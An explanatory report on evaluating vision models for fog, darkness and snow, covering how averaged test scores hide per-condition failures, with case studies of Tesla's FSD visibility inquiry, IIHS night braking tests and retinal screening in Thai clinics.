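# Testing vision models for winter, fog and low light before deployment

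## How a correct test score can hide failure in bad weather

A vision model is a program that takes in an image and returns an answer about what it contains. Hospitals use such models to sort scans, ecologists to identify animals in photographs from unattended cameras, and carmakers to spot pedestrians. Developers train a model by running it on many images with known answers and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match. Before the model goes into use, they test it on a separate set of images and usually summarize how often it is right as one figure, such as 96%. That figure can be correct even if the model fails on a foggy morning, because it depends on the weather in the test images as well as on the model.

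This report discusses two kinds of model. An image classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, such as "deer" or "tumour". An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class name and a confidence between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the detector chooses a detection threshold, and the system reports only the boxes with confidence above it. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) points out that blur, noise or fog changes the number of finds and false alarms even when the threshold stays the same.

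For safety, the most important measure is usually recall, the share of real objects that the model finds. If 200 people appear in the test images and the detector finds 190 of them, its recall is 95% and its miss rate, the share it fails to find, is 5%. Research papers more often give mean average precision (mAP), a detection score from 0 to 1 that summarises performance over all confidence thresholds.

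### Why the test has the same weather as the training data

Developers usually collect a large set of images, pay people to label them, and split them at random into a larger training set and a smaller test set. The split keeps the test images new to the model, which could otherwise score well simply by memorising images it has already processed.

A random split draws the training and test sets from the same collection of images. If 1% of the collection shows fog, so will about 1% of each set, and if the cameras ran only from April to August, neither set will contain any snow. The two sets can even share the same foggy morning, with one video frame in training and the next in the test. The test score therefore measures how well the model does on more images like the ones already collected. It doesn't show whether the images in deployment will be similar, and Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025)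 note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers often just assume they will be.

A model can score well on a random split of its data and much worse in conditions missing from its training. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) compares three ways of splitting the same data, for 112 configurations of a model that works on sensor readings rather than images. Median precision (the share of the model's answers that were right, averaged over classes) was 0.992 on a random split, 0.797 on devices absent from training and 0.532 on new subjects. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, the higher scorers tended to do less well on new devices and subjects, so choosing among them by that score would have tended to favor the weaker ones. The paper uses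 the random split only as an upper bound on what the model can achieve, which seems right. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, also warns of optimistic estimates from random splits and lists splitting by date among the remedies.

Distribution shift is a difference between the images developers used to train or test a model and the images it receives in use. Hodge and colleagues separate several forms. Weather mostly produces covariate shift, in which the images change but the rule that connects an image to its correct answer does not. If x is the image and y is the answer, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Their example is a model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The picture of a person looks different in the dark, but the correct answer is still "person". (If fewer people walked past in January, the mix of correct answers would change, which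 is label shift. If the owner changed the definition of "person" to include cyclists, that would be concept shift.) Covariate shift can cause large losses. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026), detectors trained only on images from clear days lost up to 63% of their score at night.

### The score as a weighted average

In an invented example, a camera at an unstaffed railway crossing looks along the track, a detector searches each image for people, and the system warns the approaching train if it finds one. Its builders know of four conditions, where a condition is any describable state of weather, light or season. The detector finds 97% of people on clear days, 80% at night, 70% in daytime snow and 60% in daytime fog. These are its per-condition scores, each computed only on images from that condition. To keep the arithmetic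 short, the example has no foggy or snowy nights, which would count as separate conditions.

What is the detector's recall overall? There is no answer until someone says how much of each condition there is. The formula is:

**overall score = sum over conditions of (share of the condition × score in the condition)**

A correct test score can hide failure in bad weather because it is an average over different conditions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, treats any body of data as a weighted mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras, regions or, here, weather conditions. Training and test data may contain the same domains in different proportions. The average over the mixture is the sum of each domain's average multiplied by its weight.

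Suppose the test set for the crossing has 95% clear days, 3% night, 1% snow and 1% fog. This is the test mix. The deployment mix, meaning the shares the camera meets in actual use, is 35% clear days, 45% night, 12% snow and 8% fog over the winter. Then:

- Test mix: 0.95 × 97 + 0.03 × 80 + 0.01 × 70 + 0.01 × 60 = 95.85%
- Winter deployment mix: 0.35 × 97 + 0.45 × 80 + 0.12 × 70 + 0.08 × 60 = 83.15%

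Recall falls by about 13 points, which may not sound like a disaster. Counting the people missed gives a better idea of it.

| Condition | Recall | People in test mix | Missed | People in winter mix | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 97% | 9,500 | 285 | 3,500 | 105 |
| Night | 80% | 300 | 60 | 4,500 | 900 |
| Daytime snow | 70% | 100 | 30 | 1,200 | 360 |
| Daytime fog | 60% | 100 | 40 | 800 | 320 |
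| All | | 10,000 | 415 | 10,000 | 1,685 |

Misses rise about fourfold because the mix of conditions has changed. The model and its threshold have not changed, and recall in each condition is the same as it was in the test.

Fog is a tail condition in the test mix, meaning that it makes up a small share of the data but can cause a large share of the failures. Here it accounts for 1% of the people and nearly 10% of the misses. Night is also a tail condition in the test, but it is the most common condition in winter, when it accounts for more than half of all misses even though the detector does better at night than in fog. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how badly the detector performs in each condition and how common that condition will be.

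When the formula is used for recall, the shares must be shares of people, not images, because an image of an empty foggy platform doesn't affect recall. For mAP the formula is only a rough guide, since mAP ranks the detections from all the images in a single list and can't be divided exactly by condition. The formula also treats the score for each condition as fixed, but fog varies in thickness. Meteorologists use the word for any visibility below one kilometre, yet *Fog event climatology for Zagreb Airport* (Zoldoš and Jurković, 2016) reports that visibility dropped to 200 metres or less in about 71% of the fog events in its record. If the hundred people in the test's fog images were all in thin fog, 60% is too high an estimate.

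A change in the mix of conditions does not always lower the score. Koh and colleagues trained a classifier on BDD100K, a collection of driving images, with roughly equal numbers of daytime and other images, to identify only which kinds of object were present. It scored 87.1% on the mixed images and 89.7% on images taken outside daytime. They suspect the task was too easy, because recognising tail lights is enough to tell that a car is there, while drawing an accurate box around the car in the dark is harder. The training set also contained many dark images, an advantage that the crossing camera, with 3% at night, would not have. The formula gives the effect of a change in the mix only when the score for each condition is already known.

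### Absent, rare or unreported

A test can fail to expose bad fog performance through three different faults, and they need different repairs.

**The condition is absent.** If the foggy images are removed from the crossing's test set and their 1% share goes to clear days, the score rises from 95.85% to 96.22%. The score doesn't show that fog is missing, and reweighting can't correct it, because the formula requires a recall for fog and none was measured. The evaluator can find this fault only by comparing the test set with a list of the conditions expected in use, and can fix it only with new images.

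**The condition is present but too rare to move the average.** With fog at 1% of the test mix, going from finding nobody in fog to finding everybody raises the overall score by only one point. A new version of the detector could find 97.7% of people on clear days instead of 97%, and nobody in fog. Its overall recall on the test mix would be 95.9%, slightly better than the old version's, so a team that compares versions by overall recall would ship it. Computing fog recall separately would reveal this failure, but detecting smaller changes takes more foggy images. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) left natural fog out of its BDD100K tests because the validation set held only 13 foggy images, too few to be representative.

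**The condition is well covered but never reported separately.** Suppose the railway's test mix matches the winter mix, but the railway publishes only the total score, 83.15%. A second detector that found 89% of people at night and 10% in fog would score 83.2%. The totals are nearly identical and don't show that the second detector misses 90% of people in fog. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about groups of people: with 90 data points from one group and 10 from another, a system that is always right on the larger group and always wrong on the smaller has an accuracy of 90%.

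Medical researchers call this hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the labels did not distinguish, such as the visually different tumours that share the label "lung cancer". *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) recommends evaluating each relevant subset separately, because the larger subsets can dominate any measure computed on the whole test set. This is the easiest of the three faults to fix because the images already exist. However, a label that records only "person" and a bounding box doesn't record fog, so someone has to tag each image with its weather and light before recalculating the scores.

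### Weather comes in spells

Bad weather can make a detector at a crossing miss many people in a short period. Other rare causes of failure, such as a person carrying a mattress or wearing a carnival costume, are scattered. The detector may miss one person on Tuesday and another three weeks later, so the owner has time to look into each case.

Zoldoš and Jurković counted 1,336 fog events at Zagreb Airport between 1994 and 2015. About 63% lasted more than three hours and 38% more than six. (They excluded fog that lasted less than an hour, so a full count would include more short episodes.) Suppose ten people an hour walk over the railway crossing during six hours of fog. At a miss rate of 40%, the detector will miss about 24 of the 60, whereas someone relying on the test score of 95.85% would have expected it to miss two or three. The average over a year may still match the weighted formula,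 but the misses are concentrated in periods of fog. A backup that copes with one miss a day may not cope with 24 in six hours, especially if it depends on the train driver's eyesight, which gets worse in the same fog.

Installing the same detector at many railway crossings does not spread the risk from fog much. *Dutch fog* (Izett, van de Wiel and colleagues, 2019) examined weather stations in the Netherlands that were on average 30 kilometres from their nearest neighbour. When one station had fog, at least one other had it within a few hours in more than 90% of cases. A railway that uses the same detector across a region should therefore expect several of them to degrade on the same morning. The study also found that the amount of fog varies widely between years. Roughly 9% of observations were foggy in 1958, compared with 4% in 1959, so a single winter's trial is an unreliable basis for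 estimating the mix of weather in deployment.

### Why clear days fill the datasets

The season when a team collects its images explains much of the imbalance. At Zagreb, about 85% of fog events fell between September and February. In an average year, a team recording there from April to August would encounter only about seven of the year's roughly 60 fog events. It would capture those only if it was filming at the time, whereas it could film in clear daylight on most days.

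*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) attributes the lasting clear-weather bias of driving datasets to how costly and unsafe it is to collect and label bad-weather images. The gap is widest for some of the conditions that matter most here. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, finds that several widely used driving benchmarks include night and rain, but fewer document fog, snow or glare.

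Labelling is also harder, because annotators have to mark where the people are, and in thick fog or darkness parts of an image can be unreadable even to a human. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), a driving dataset of fog, night, rain and snow, addressed this by recording each route again in clear daylight, so that annotators could consult a readable picture of the same place. Labelling every pixel of one image took 3.3 hours on average. A team with a fixed budget and a target number of images therefore has a strong incentive to leave out the foggy ones.

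## Deployed systems that failed in glare, fog, darkness or poor light

Camera-based systems have failed in poor visibility both on public roads and in clinics. Outsiders seldom learn what these systems' test sets contained, so they often can't tell whether better testing would have exposed the problem. US investigators have described the failures of Tesla's driver assistance in some detail, but almost nothing about its test data is public. By contrast, an insurers' institute published its test of automatic braking for pedestrians, but for about three years it ran that test only in daylight. A system that screened photographs of the eye in Thai clinics was also used in poor light, but it rejected many of the bad photographs instead of giving a result.

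### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver assistance software. It does most of the driving, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and FSD now detects the road, other vehicles and pedestrians with cameras alone. During that change Tesla introduced degradation detection, a function meant to warn the driver when the cameras no longer give a reliable view.

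The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle defects, opened an inquiry into FSD in poor visibility on October 17, 2024, after four reported crashes. The inquiry covered about 2.4 million vehicles. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million. According to Electrek (2026), a news site, this is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

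NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of the investigation, lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, again with a missing or late warning. In each of these, FSD lost track of or never detected a vehicle ahead.

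In the additional crashes, the detector missed a vehicle and the degradation detection failed to identify in time that the detector had become unreliable, which left the driver to respond. Tesla requires active supervision, and a driver can often see glare or fog, but can do so without knowing whether the software still works in those conditions. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2 letter to Tesla, NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to act.

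The same letter asks Tesla whether several of its public claims are accurate. Elon Musk, the chief executive, had written that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The company's account had claimed that FSD could drive in "whiteout conditions".

Nine crashes is probably an undercount. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. A test set with no weather tags has the same problem. NHTSA has asked for the miles driven each month by vehicle model and driving mode, but not by weather, so those figures alone would not give a crash rate for fog.

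#### An update, and the argument over radar

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection on June 28, 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. That is a weak claim for a repair, because the other six crashes would apparently not have changed, and "affected" could mean no more than an earlier warning. In the summary that opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA extends its concern to the function "both as originally deployed and later updated" and adds six more recent incidents for analysis. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

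Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation from glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description of the capability, the test results, and a list of the hardware and software versions that have it.

Musk argues for using cameras alone because several sensors can contradict each other. According to the Chinese car column 试驾备忘录 (2026), in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (roughly, "Is the lack of radar to blame?"), he thinks making the system choose between conflicting radar and camera readings is more dangerous than relying on one sensor. Tesla developed its own high-precision radar and fitted it to some cars, but gave it up on the grounds that it added more noise than useful signal. Most Chinese carmakers have instead added lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as a backup for when cameras perform poorly.

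The argument about conflicting sensors is reasonable as engineering, but it doesn't address the defect NHTSA alleges. The agency is investigating whether FSD detects that its view has degraded and warns the driver in time. A camera-only car could do that, and adding radar wouldn't guarantee it. Radar is still relevant because it might have detected the vehicle ahead when the cameras did not. Tesla gave the agency an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The letter gives only the document's title, which is weak evidence of what it contains.

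#### What the regulator asked for

The July letter contains 24 requests. Several of them are close to what an evaluator would want to know about any vision system in bad weather:

- The greatest distance at which the system can detect an object, and the greatest at which it can classify one, in clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where severity varies, Tesla is to give the visibility range or fog density for each figure.
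- The conditions that the degradation detection recognises and those it can't recognise, with the time from when an obscurity comes into view to when the system recognises it and alerts the driver.
- For two versions of the function, the size of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in each, and the counts of correct and false alarms.
- Changes since April 2023 that Tesla made to reduce false braking and slowdowns in reduced visibility, and any trade-offs it observed.

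Detection distance is useful to ask about because a detector can find an object too late. At 105 km/h a car covers about 29 metres a second. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs v²/2a = 29²/14, or about 60 metres, to stop, plus the distance it travels before the brakes act. Suppose its system detects a stopped lorry at 150 metres in clear air and at 50 metres in fog. The car can stop in time in clear air but hits the lorry in fog, although a recall figure that ignores distance would count the lorry as found in both cases.

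The last item on the list matters because a system that reacts to every patch of haze will brake unnecessarily. Raising the threshold for such reactions reduces false alarms but may increase misses. The letter requests counts of both because the trade-off can't be measured without them.

The letter covers reduced visibility, which NHTSA defines as circumstances that the vehicle can't clear. NHTSA notes that wipers and headlights may clear general rain and darkness, so the inquiry concentrates on glare, fog and dust.

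Tesla had until August 12, 2026 to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved eight of the answers to September 23, among them those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and photon-counting. It did not move the answers on detection distances or on the number of fog, glare and dust examples. These NHTSA documents contain the questions but none of Tesla's replies. On December 5, 2026 试驾备忘录 still treated the matter as unsettled, and reported that version 15 of FSD, released in November, had changed how the car controls its speed in bad weather. (The article carries a notice that AI generated it from public information, so it is thin evidence for the state of the inquiry.)

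None of these files includes the mix of conditions in Tesla's tests, so they don't establish that the company tested mostly in sunshine and missed the problem. Tesla may have tested on plenty of foggy and dusty images and accepted the results. It may have tested the detector thoroughly but hardly tested the degradation detection, or set the alert threshold high to spare drivers false alarms. In some of the crashes, glare may also have left too little information in the image for any model to work with. More test images would then have revealed the limit but not removed it.

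### Automatic braking that IIHS rated in daylight

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) warns a driver who is about to hit someone and applies the brakes if necessary. Most versions use a camera, often with radar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, began rating these systems in 2019. It drove cars at a dummy on a test track in daylight and rated each system superior, advanced, basic or no credit. The tests did not cover night driving, so a car could earn the top rating even if its system failed in the dark.

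The rating influenced what carmakers built. IIHS soon required an advanced or superior result for its safety awards. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that only one in five of the vehicles it tested earned superior at that point, and that nearly half of the systems did two years later. By then nearly nine in ten new models offered the feature.

#### What happened in real crashes

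In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino, then vice president of research at IIHS, examined whether the systems prevented crashes on real roads. She analyzed nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes of vehicles from model years 2017 to 2020. She chose models on which the system was optional so that she could compare otherwise identical cars with and without it. She also accounted for headlight quality and the driver's age and gender.

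She used two methods. One compared pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year. The other, quasi-induced exposure, requires no data on how far each car drove or in what light. It compares the number of pedestrian crashes with the number of crashes of a kind that the system can't influence. Suppose cars without the system had 100 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 of those other crashes, and cars with it had 68. The ratio between the two groups is 0.68, a reduction of 32%. If one group had driven more, both kinds of crash would have risen and the ratio would have stayed about the same.

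Across all conditions the systems went with 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 29% to 30% fewer that caused injury. For nearly 650 of the crashes there was enough detail to separate the results by light, speed limit and whether the car was turning:

| Circumstances | Change in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | 33% lower |
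| Night, without artificial lighting | no difference |
| Speed limit 25 mph or less | 32% lower |
| Speed limit 30–35 mph | 34% lower |
| Speed limit 50 mph or more | no reduction |
| Car turning | no reduction |

The overall figure of about 27% is a weighted average, like the one for the railway crossing. The weights are shares of all pedestrian crashes, and fatal crashes have a different mix. According to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022), more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads. If the systems prevented none of those crashes and a third of all other fatal ones, they would prevent less than 22% of fatal crashes overall (two thirds of 33%). The share would probably be lower still, since Cicchino found no evidence of a benefit at high speed limits either.

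The crash data alone don't establish how much darkness is to blame. Finding no evidence of an effect doesn't show that there is none, especially when 650 crashes are divided into small groups by light condition. Unlit roads also tend to be fast, so part of the gap at night could come from speed. A test track can separate the effects of darkness and speed, because testers there control the speed and turn off the lights.

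#### The same cars in the dark

IIHS ran its standard test on eight small SUVs in full darkness on a covered track, once with high beams and once with low beams. Excluding the one car that relied on radar alone, performance generally fell enough to lower a superior rating to advanced with high beams and to basic with low beams. Speed is therefore unlikely to explain all of the night result.

The eight cars' sensors and headlights did not reliably predict their results at night. The radar-only car, a Volkswagen Taos, did essentially as well in the dark as in daylight, as expected, since radar doesn't need light, but it was the worst of the eight in daylight. The two best cars at night combined camera and radar, but two cars with only cameras did about as well as three others that had both. The two cars that performed worst with low beams had headlights that IIHS rated good.

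The first official night ratings followed in August 2022, and IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) describes how the tests were run. The light around the track had to stay below 1 lux, which IIHS compares to the light of a full moon. In one scenario, an adult dummy crossed the road in front of the car, which was travelling at 12 or 25 mph. In the other, the dummy stood near the edge of the lane, facing away, while the car approached at 25 or 37 mph. Each result was the average speed reduction over five runs on dry pavement, again with both kinds of beam.

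In IIHS's night ratings of 23 midsize cars, midsize SUVs and small pickups, four earned superior, seven advanced, eight basic and four no credit. The top two ratings went to 11 vehicles, down from 19 of the same 23 in daylight. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in both scenarios at every speed with both low and high beams. The vehicles that earned no credit barely slowed, or didn't slow at all, in several scenarios. Three of the eight basic ratings went to Volkswagen models that use only radar, and IIHS calculated those from the daylight results, so they weren't caused by darkness.

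Of the 12 vehicles with a basic rating or no credit at night, eight had earned superior or advanced by day, so a buyer who relied on the daylight rating would have had no warning about them. Unlike the Tesla files, these results are direct evidence of a gap in an evaluation. However, the gap is in the IIHS's test, and the results don't show what testing the carmakers themselves had done in the dark.

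#### After the night test

In 2024 IIHS replaced its separate day and night ratings with a single one. IIHS's *Front crash prevention* describes the current test, which has three scenarios. The two involving adults take place in the dark, and the third, in which a child runs out from behind parked vehicles, takes place in daylight. A single rating brings back some of the risk that a good result in one lighting condition hides a bad result in the other. That risk seems small here, because a system that failed in the dark would lose most of its chances to score.

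To earn the 2026 Top Safety Pick+ award, a car needs the top result in that test, now called good. IIHS (2026) listed 45 winners in March, and *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (IIHS, 2026) added four in July. The Volkswagen Atlas and the Ford Explorer, both rated only basic at night in 2022, received the lesser Top Safety Pick, which requires at least an acceptable pedestrian rating. Carmakers can evidently build systems that pass a night test once such a test is in use. However, a list of winners doesn't show what share of all new cars pass, and it doesn't cover older cars already on the road.

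The Tesla Cybertruck is among the 45 and is also one of the models in the NHTSA inquiry. These facts are compatible because the IIHS rating covers emergency braking for pedestrians in daylight and darkness, while the inquiry concerns FSD and its warnings in glare, fog and dust, which the IIHS scenarios don't include.

In the dark, small changes to the scene can make a large difference to performance. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) tested three 2023-model SUVs, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, as each approached a crossing dummy at 40 km/h. The researchers set the street lighting to 0, 10 or 20 lux and dressed the dummy in black, in white, in a reflective running jacket, or in black with reflective strips at the joints, which make a walking person easier for human drivers to recognise.

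The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 trials. The Honda hit it in 84% of its trials, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the dummy with the reflective strips, whatever the street lighting, although both slowed in some trials when it wore plain black. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken the human outline into segments that the software didn't recognise as a person. They call the result concerning because road workers and emergency crews wear similar strips, although on brighter clothing that the tests did not include.

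The 59% shouldn't be read as a crash rate, because it gives every combination of clothing and lighting about the same weight, and few people walk around at night with reflective strips on every joint. The differences between combinations are more useful. With the Mazda on low beams and the dummy in black, the average speed reduction rose from 30% without street lighting to 84% with 20 lux of it. In the Honda, extra lighting helped when the dummy wore black or white but had no effect when it wore the jacket or the strips. Kidd and Spivey also warn that standard dummies may encourage carmakers to design for the dummy, and recommend that testers vary its clothes. A single line for "night" in a list of conditions can therefore hide large differences, and the crossing camera's 80% at night might average results for people in dark coats with results for track workers in reflective vests.

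Two of these three SUVs had radar as well as cameras. The 2019 Forester in the earlier tests had only cameras. If the 2023 model was the same, by far the best system had no radar. That gives some support to Tesla's view that cameras can be enough, at least in the dark with headlights on. Headlights don't remove fog, dust or glare from a low sun, so the result is little evidence of how cameras perform in the conditions in the NHTSA inquiry.

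### Eye photographs that the system refused to grade

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't treated in time. In Thailand's screening program for diabetic patients, nurses photograph the back of the eye and a specialist elsewhere reviews the photograph, which could take up to ten weeks. Google developed a model that grades the photograph within minutes and shows the nurse whether the patient needs to see a specialist.

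The testing before deployment was strong in most respects. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program*, ran the model on 25,326 photographs from the Thai programme itself. It found 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the human graders, with a slightly higher rate of false alarms. The test set contained only gradable photographs, which is sensible for comparing a model with people because an unreadable photograph has no agreed answer. But the 97% figure therefore applies only to patients whose photographs are good enough to grade, and a clinic can't use it to predict how many patients that will be.

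Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed the system in use at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. In the first six months, nurses put 1,838 images through the system, and it rejected 21% of them as too poor to grade. Room lighting was one cause. The camera needs a wide pupil to get a clear picture of the retina, and pupils widen in the dark, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. Nurses had always worked in unsuitable lighting, but it became a serious obstacle only when their images had to meet the model's quality standard.

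Under that standard, the system rejected photographs with some blur or a dark area, even when the model could have made a confident prediction. Nurses retook pictures, and some found this frustrating because they could read images the system had rejected. The study's rules required a referral to an eye specialist for any patient with an ungradable image, which could mean a long journey and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes.

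These are real drawbacks, but someone can count refusals, which is a great advantage over silent failures. The clinics knew which patients had no result, and the researchers could work out the 21% from the system's own records. A detector that misses someone leaves no such record. In the crossing example, an image of an empty track and an image of a person hidden in fog both produce no boxes, so they look the same in the log. The railway would find out about the person only if somebody labelled the image afterwards or an accident happened.

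Tesla's degradation detection, the function alleged to be defective, was meant to provide the same advantage by warning drivers of a failure they can't see. A system that is meant to detect when its images are too poor to use therefore needs a second test, of how reliably it does so. Suppose the railway adds a function that recognises fog and slows the trains. In the earlier table for winter, the detector missed 320 people in fog. If the function recognises 90% of the fog, and the misses are spread evenly, 32 of those people would still go undetected while the train ran at normal speed. Making the function more sensitive would reduce that number but also slow trains on mornings with harmless haze, much as Google's strict standard sent healthy patients to specialists.

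In Thailand the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists looked at ungradable photographs together with the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral, which spared some patients the journey. The team also held workshops with nurses and specialists at future sites to plan how screening would work there. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues then published a prospective study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022), which followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The model found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, and the specialists who checked the photographs found 84.8%. This time the results included patients with unusable photographs. Of all patients, 31.5% received a referral for signs of disease, an ungradable image or poor eyesight.

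## What fog, darkness and snow do to an image and to the model

Nurses in Thailand could read some of the eye photographs that the screening system rejected, so those photographs still contained the useful detail. In other images, fog, darkness or snow leaves too little of an object visible for any person or program to find it. An evaluator has to tell these cases apart, because training on more images can help only if the image still contains the information needed.

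### Fog reduces contrast with distance

Fog is a cloud of tiny water droplets. They scatter away some of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and they scatter daylight into the camera, so distant objects fade into grey. Researchers usually describe this with Koschmieder's model, which *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) gives as:

**I(x) = J(x) t(x) + A (1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β d(x))**

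- I(x) is the brightness that the camera records at pixel x.
- J(x) is the brightness it would record there in clear air.
- t(x), the transmission, is the share of the object's light that gets through the fog.
- A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of the fog itself.
- d(x) is the distance to the object in metres, and β is the attenuation coefficient, which is larger in thicker fog.

If a person in a dark coat stands in front of pale gravel at about the same distance, both have the same t. Subtracting one brightness from the other cancels the term with A and leaves t times the difference in clear air, so t is the share of the contrast that remains.

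Visibility is the distance at which t falls to an agreed minimum. If the minimum is 2%, then β = 3.912 / visibility, because exp(−3.912) = 0.02. With visibility of 100 metres, β is 0.039 per metre, and a person 50 metres away keeps exp(−0.039 × 50), or about 14%, of their contrast. An ordinary image has 256 levels of brightness. If the coat and the gravel differ by 100 levels in clear air, they differ by about 14 at 50 metres, 2 at 100 metres and 0.3 at 150 metres, where rounding can erase the difference. (This ignores the adjustments that cameras make to brightness.)

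Some sources use 5% instead of 2%. *Optimized Quality of Service prediction in FSO Links over South Africa* (2024), a study of optical communication, uses 2% for its own links but notes that airports use 5% for runway visibility. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, uses 5%, which gives a β of 0.03 for visibility of 100 metres. The person at 50 metres would then keep 22% of their contrast instead of 14%. Two tests "at 100 metres visibility" can therefore involve different fog, so comparing them by β is safer.

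The formula assumes uniform fog lit by the sky. At night, the fog also scatters back light from nearby lamps. In camera recordings for *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), the brightest night images were the foggy ones, partly because the droplets scattered the car's own light across much of the frame.

A gradual loss of contrast can cause a sudden loss of detections when it pushes confidence below the detection threshold. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, added ten levels of artificial fog to videos of drones. In one example frame, the detector found the drone only at the two thinnest levels. Across the test set, mAP was 96% lower in the thickest fog than in clear air, mainly because recall and confidence fell. The fog was thicker toward the centre of the image instead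 of following true distance, so the levels don't correspond to visibility in metres. Still, the result is a good reason to test several densities of fog.

If t and A are known, solving the formula for J is easy and removes the fog, but it also amplifies noise, the random variation in brightness that every camera produces. *Multi-Scale Single Image Dehazing Using Laplacian and Gaussian Pyramids* (2021) shows that the calculation divides the noise by t, making it seven times larger at 14% transmission and fifty times larger at 2%. *Joint Defogging and Demosaicking* (2016) found in simulations that noise too faint to notice in the foggy image can become obvious in the distant parts of the restored one.

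### Darkness leaves few photons, and headlights too many

Light arrives as photons at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies between exposures with a standard deviation of √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N = √N. A pixel that collects 100 photons has a ratio of 10, and one that collects 10,000 has a ratio of 100. Cooling the sensor or improving its electronics can reduce other kinds of noise, but *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) explains that photon noise comes from the light itself and sets a limit for any ordinary camera.

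Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024), in *ISETHDR*, estimate that in large parts of a night driving scene a small pixel collects only a few dozen photons during a 16-millisecond exposure. Suppose the background gives 36 photons per pixel and a person's coat gives 30. The difference of 6 is smaller than its random variation, about 8, so comparing one pixel from each is unreliable. Averaging over 100 pixels of each reduces the variation to about 0.8, which makes the difference easy to detect. This is why a detector may find a nearby person in the dark but miss a distant one, who covers fewer pixels.

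In *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference*, Ma, Laydevant and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on small pictures of clothing. Information about the garment type fell rapidly once a whole picture contained fewer than about 10,000 to 100,000 photons. The accuracy of a network trained on pictures that dark also fell, so unfamiliarity with darkness can't explain the result. At the usual 28 × 28 pixels, that threshold is about 13 to 130 photons per pixel, which includes the estimate for night driving. The comparison is rough because a person near a road camera can cover many more pixels.

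A longer exposure collects more photons, but quadrupling it only doubles the signal-to-noise ratio and makes moving objects blur more. A cyclist at 20 km/h travels 9 centimetres during a 16-millisecond exposure and 36 centimetres during a 64-millisecond one. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, night images were the blurriest, possibly because the camera had lengthened the exposure automatically.

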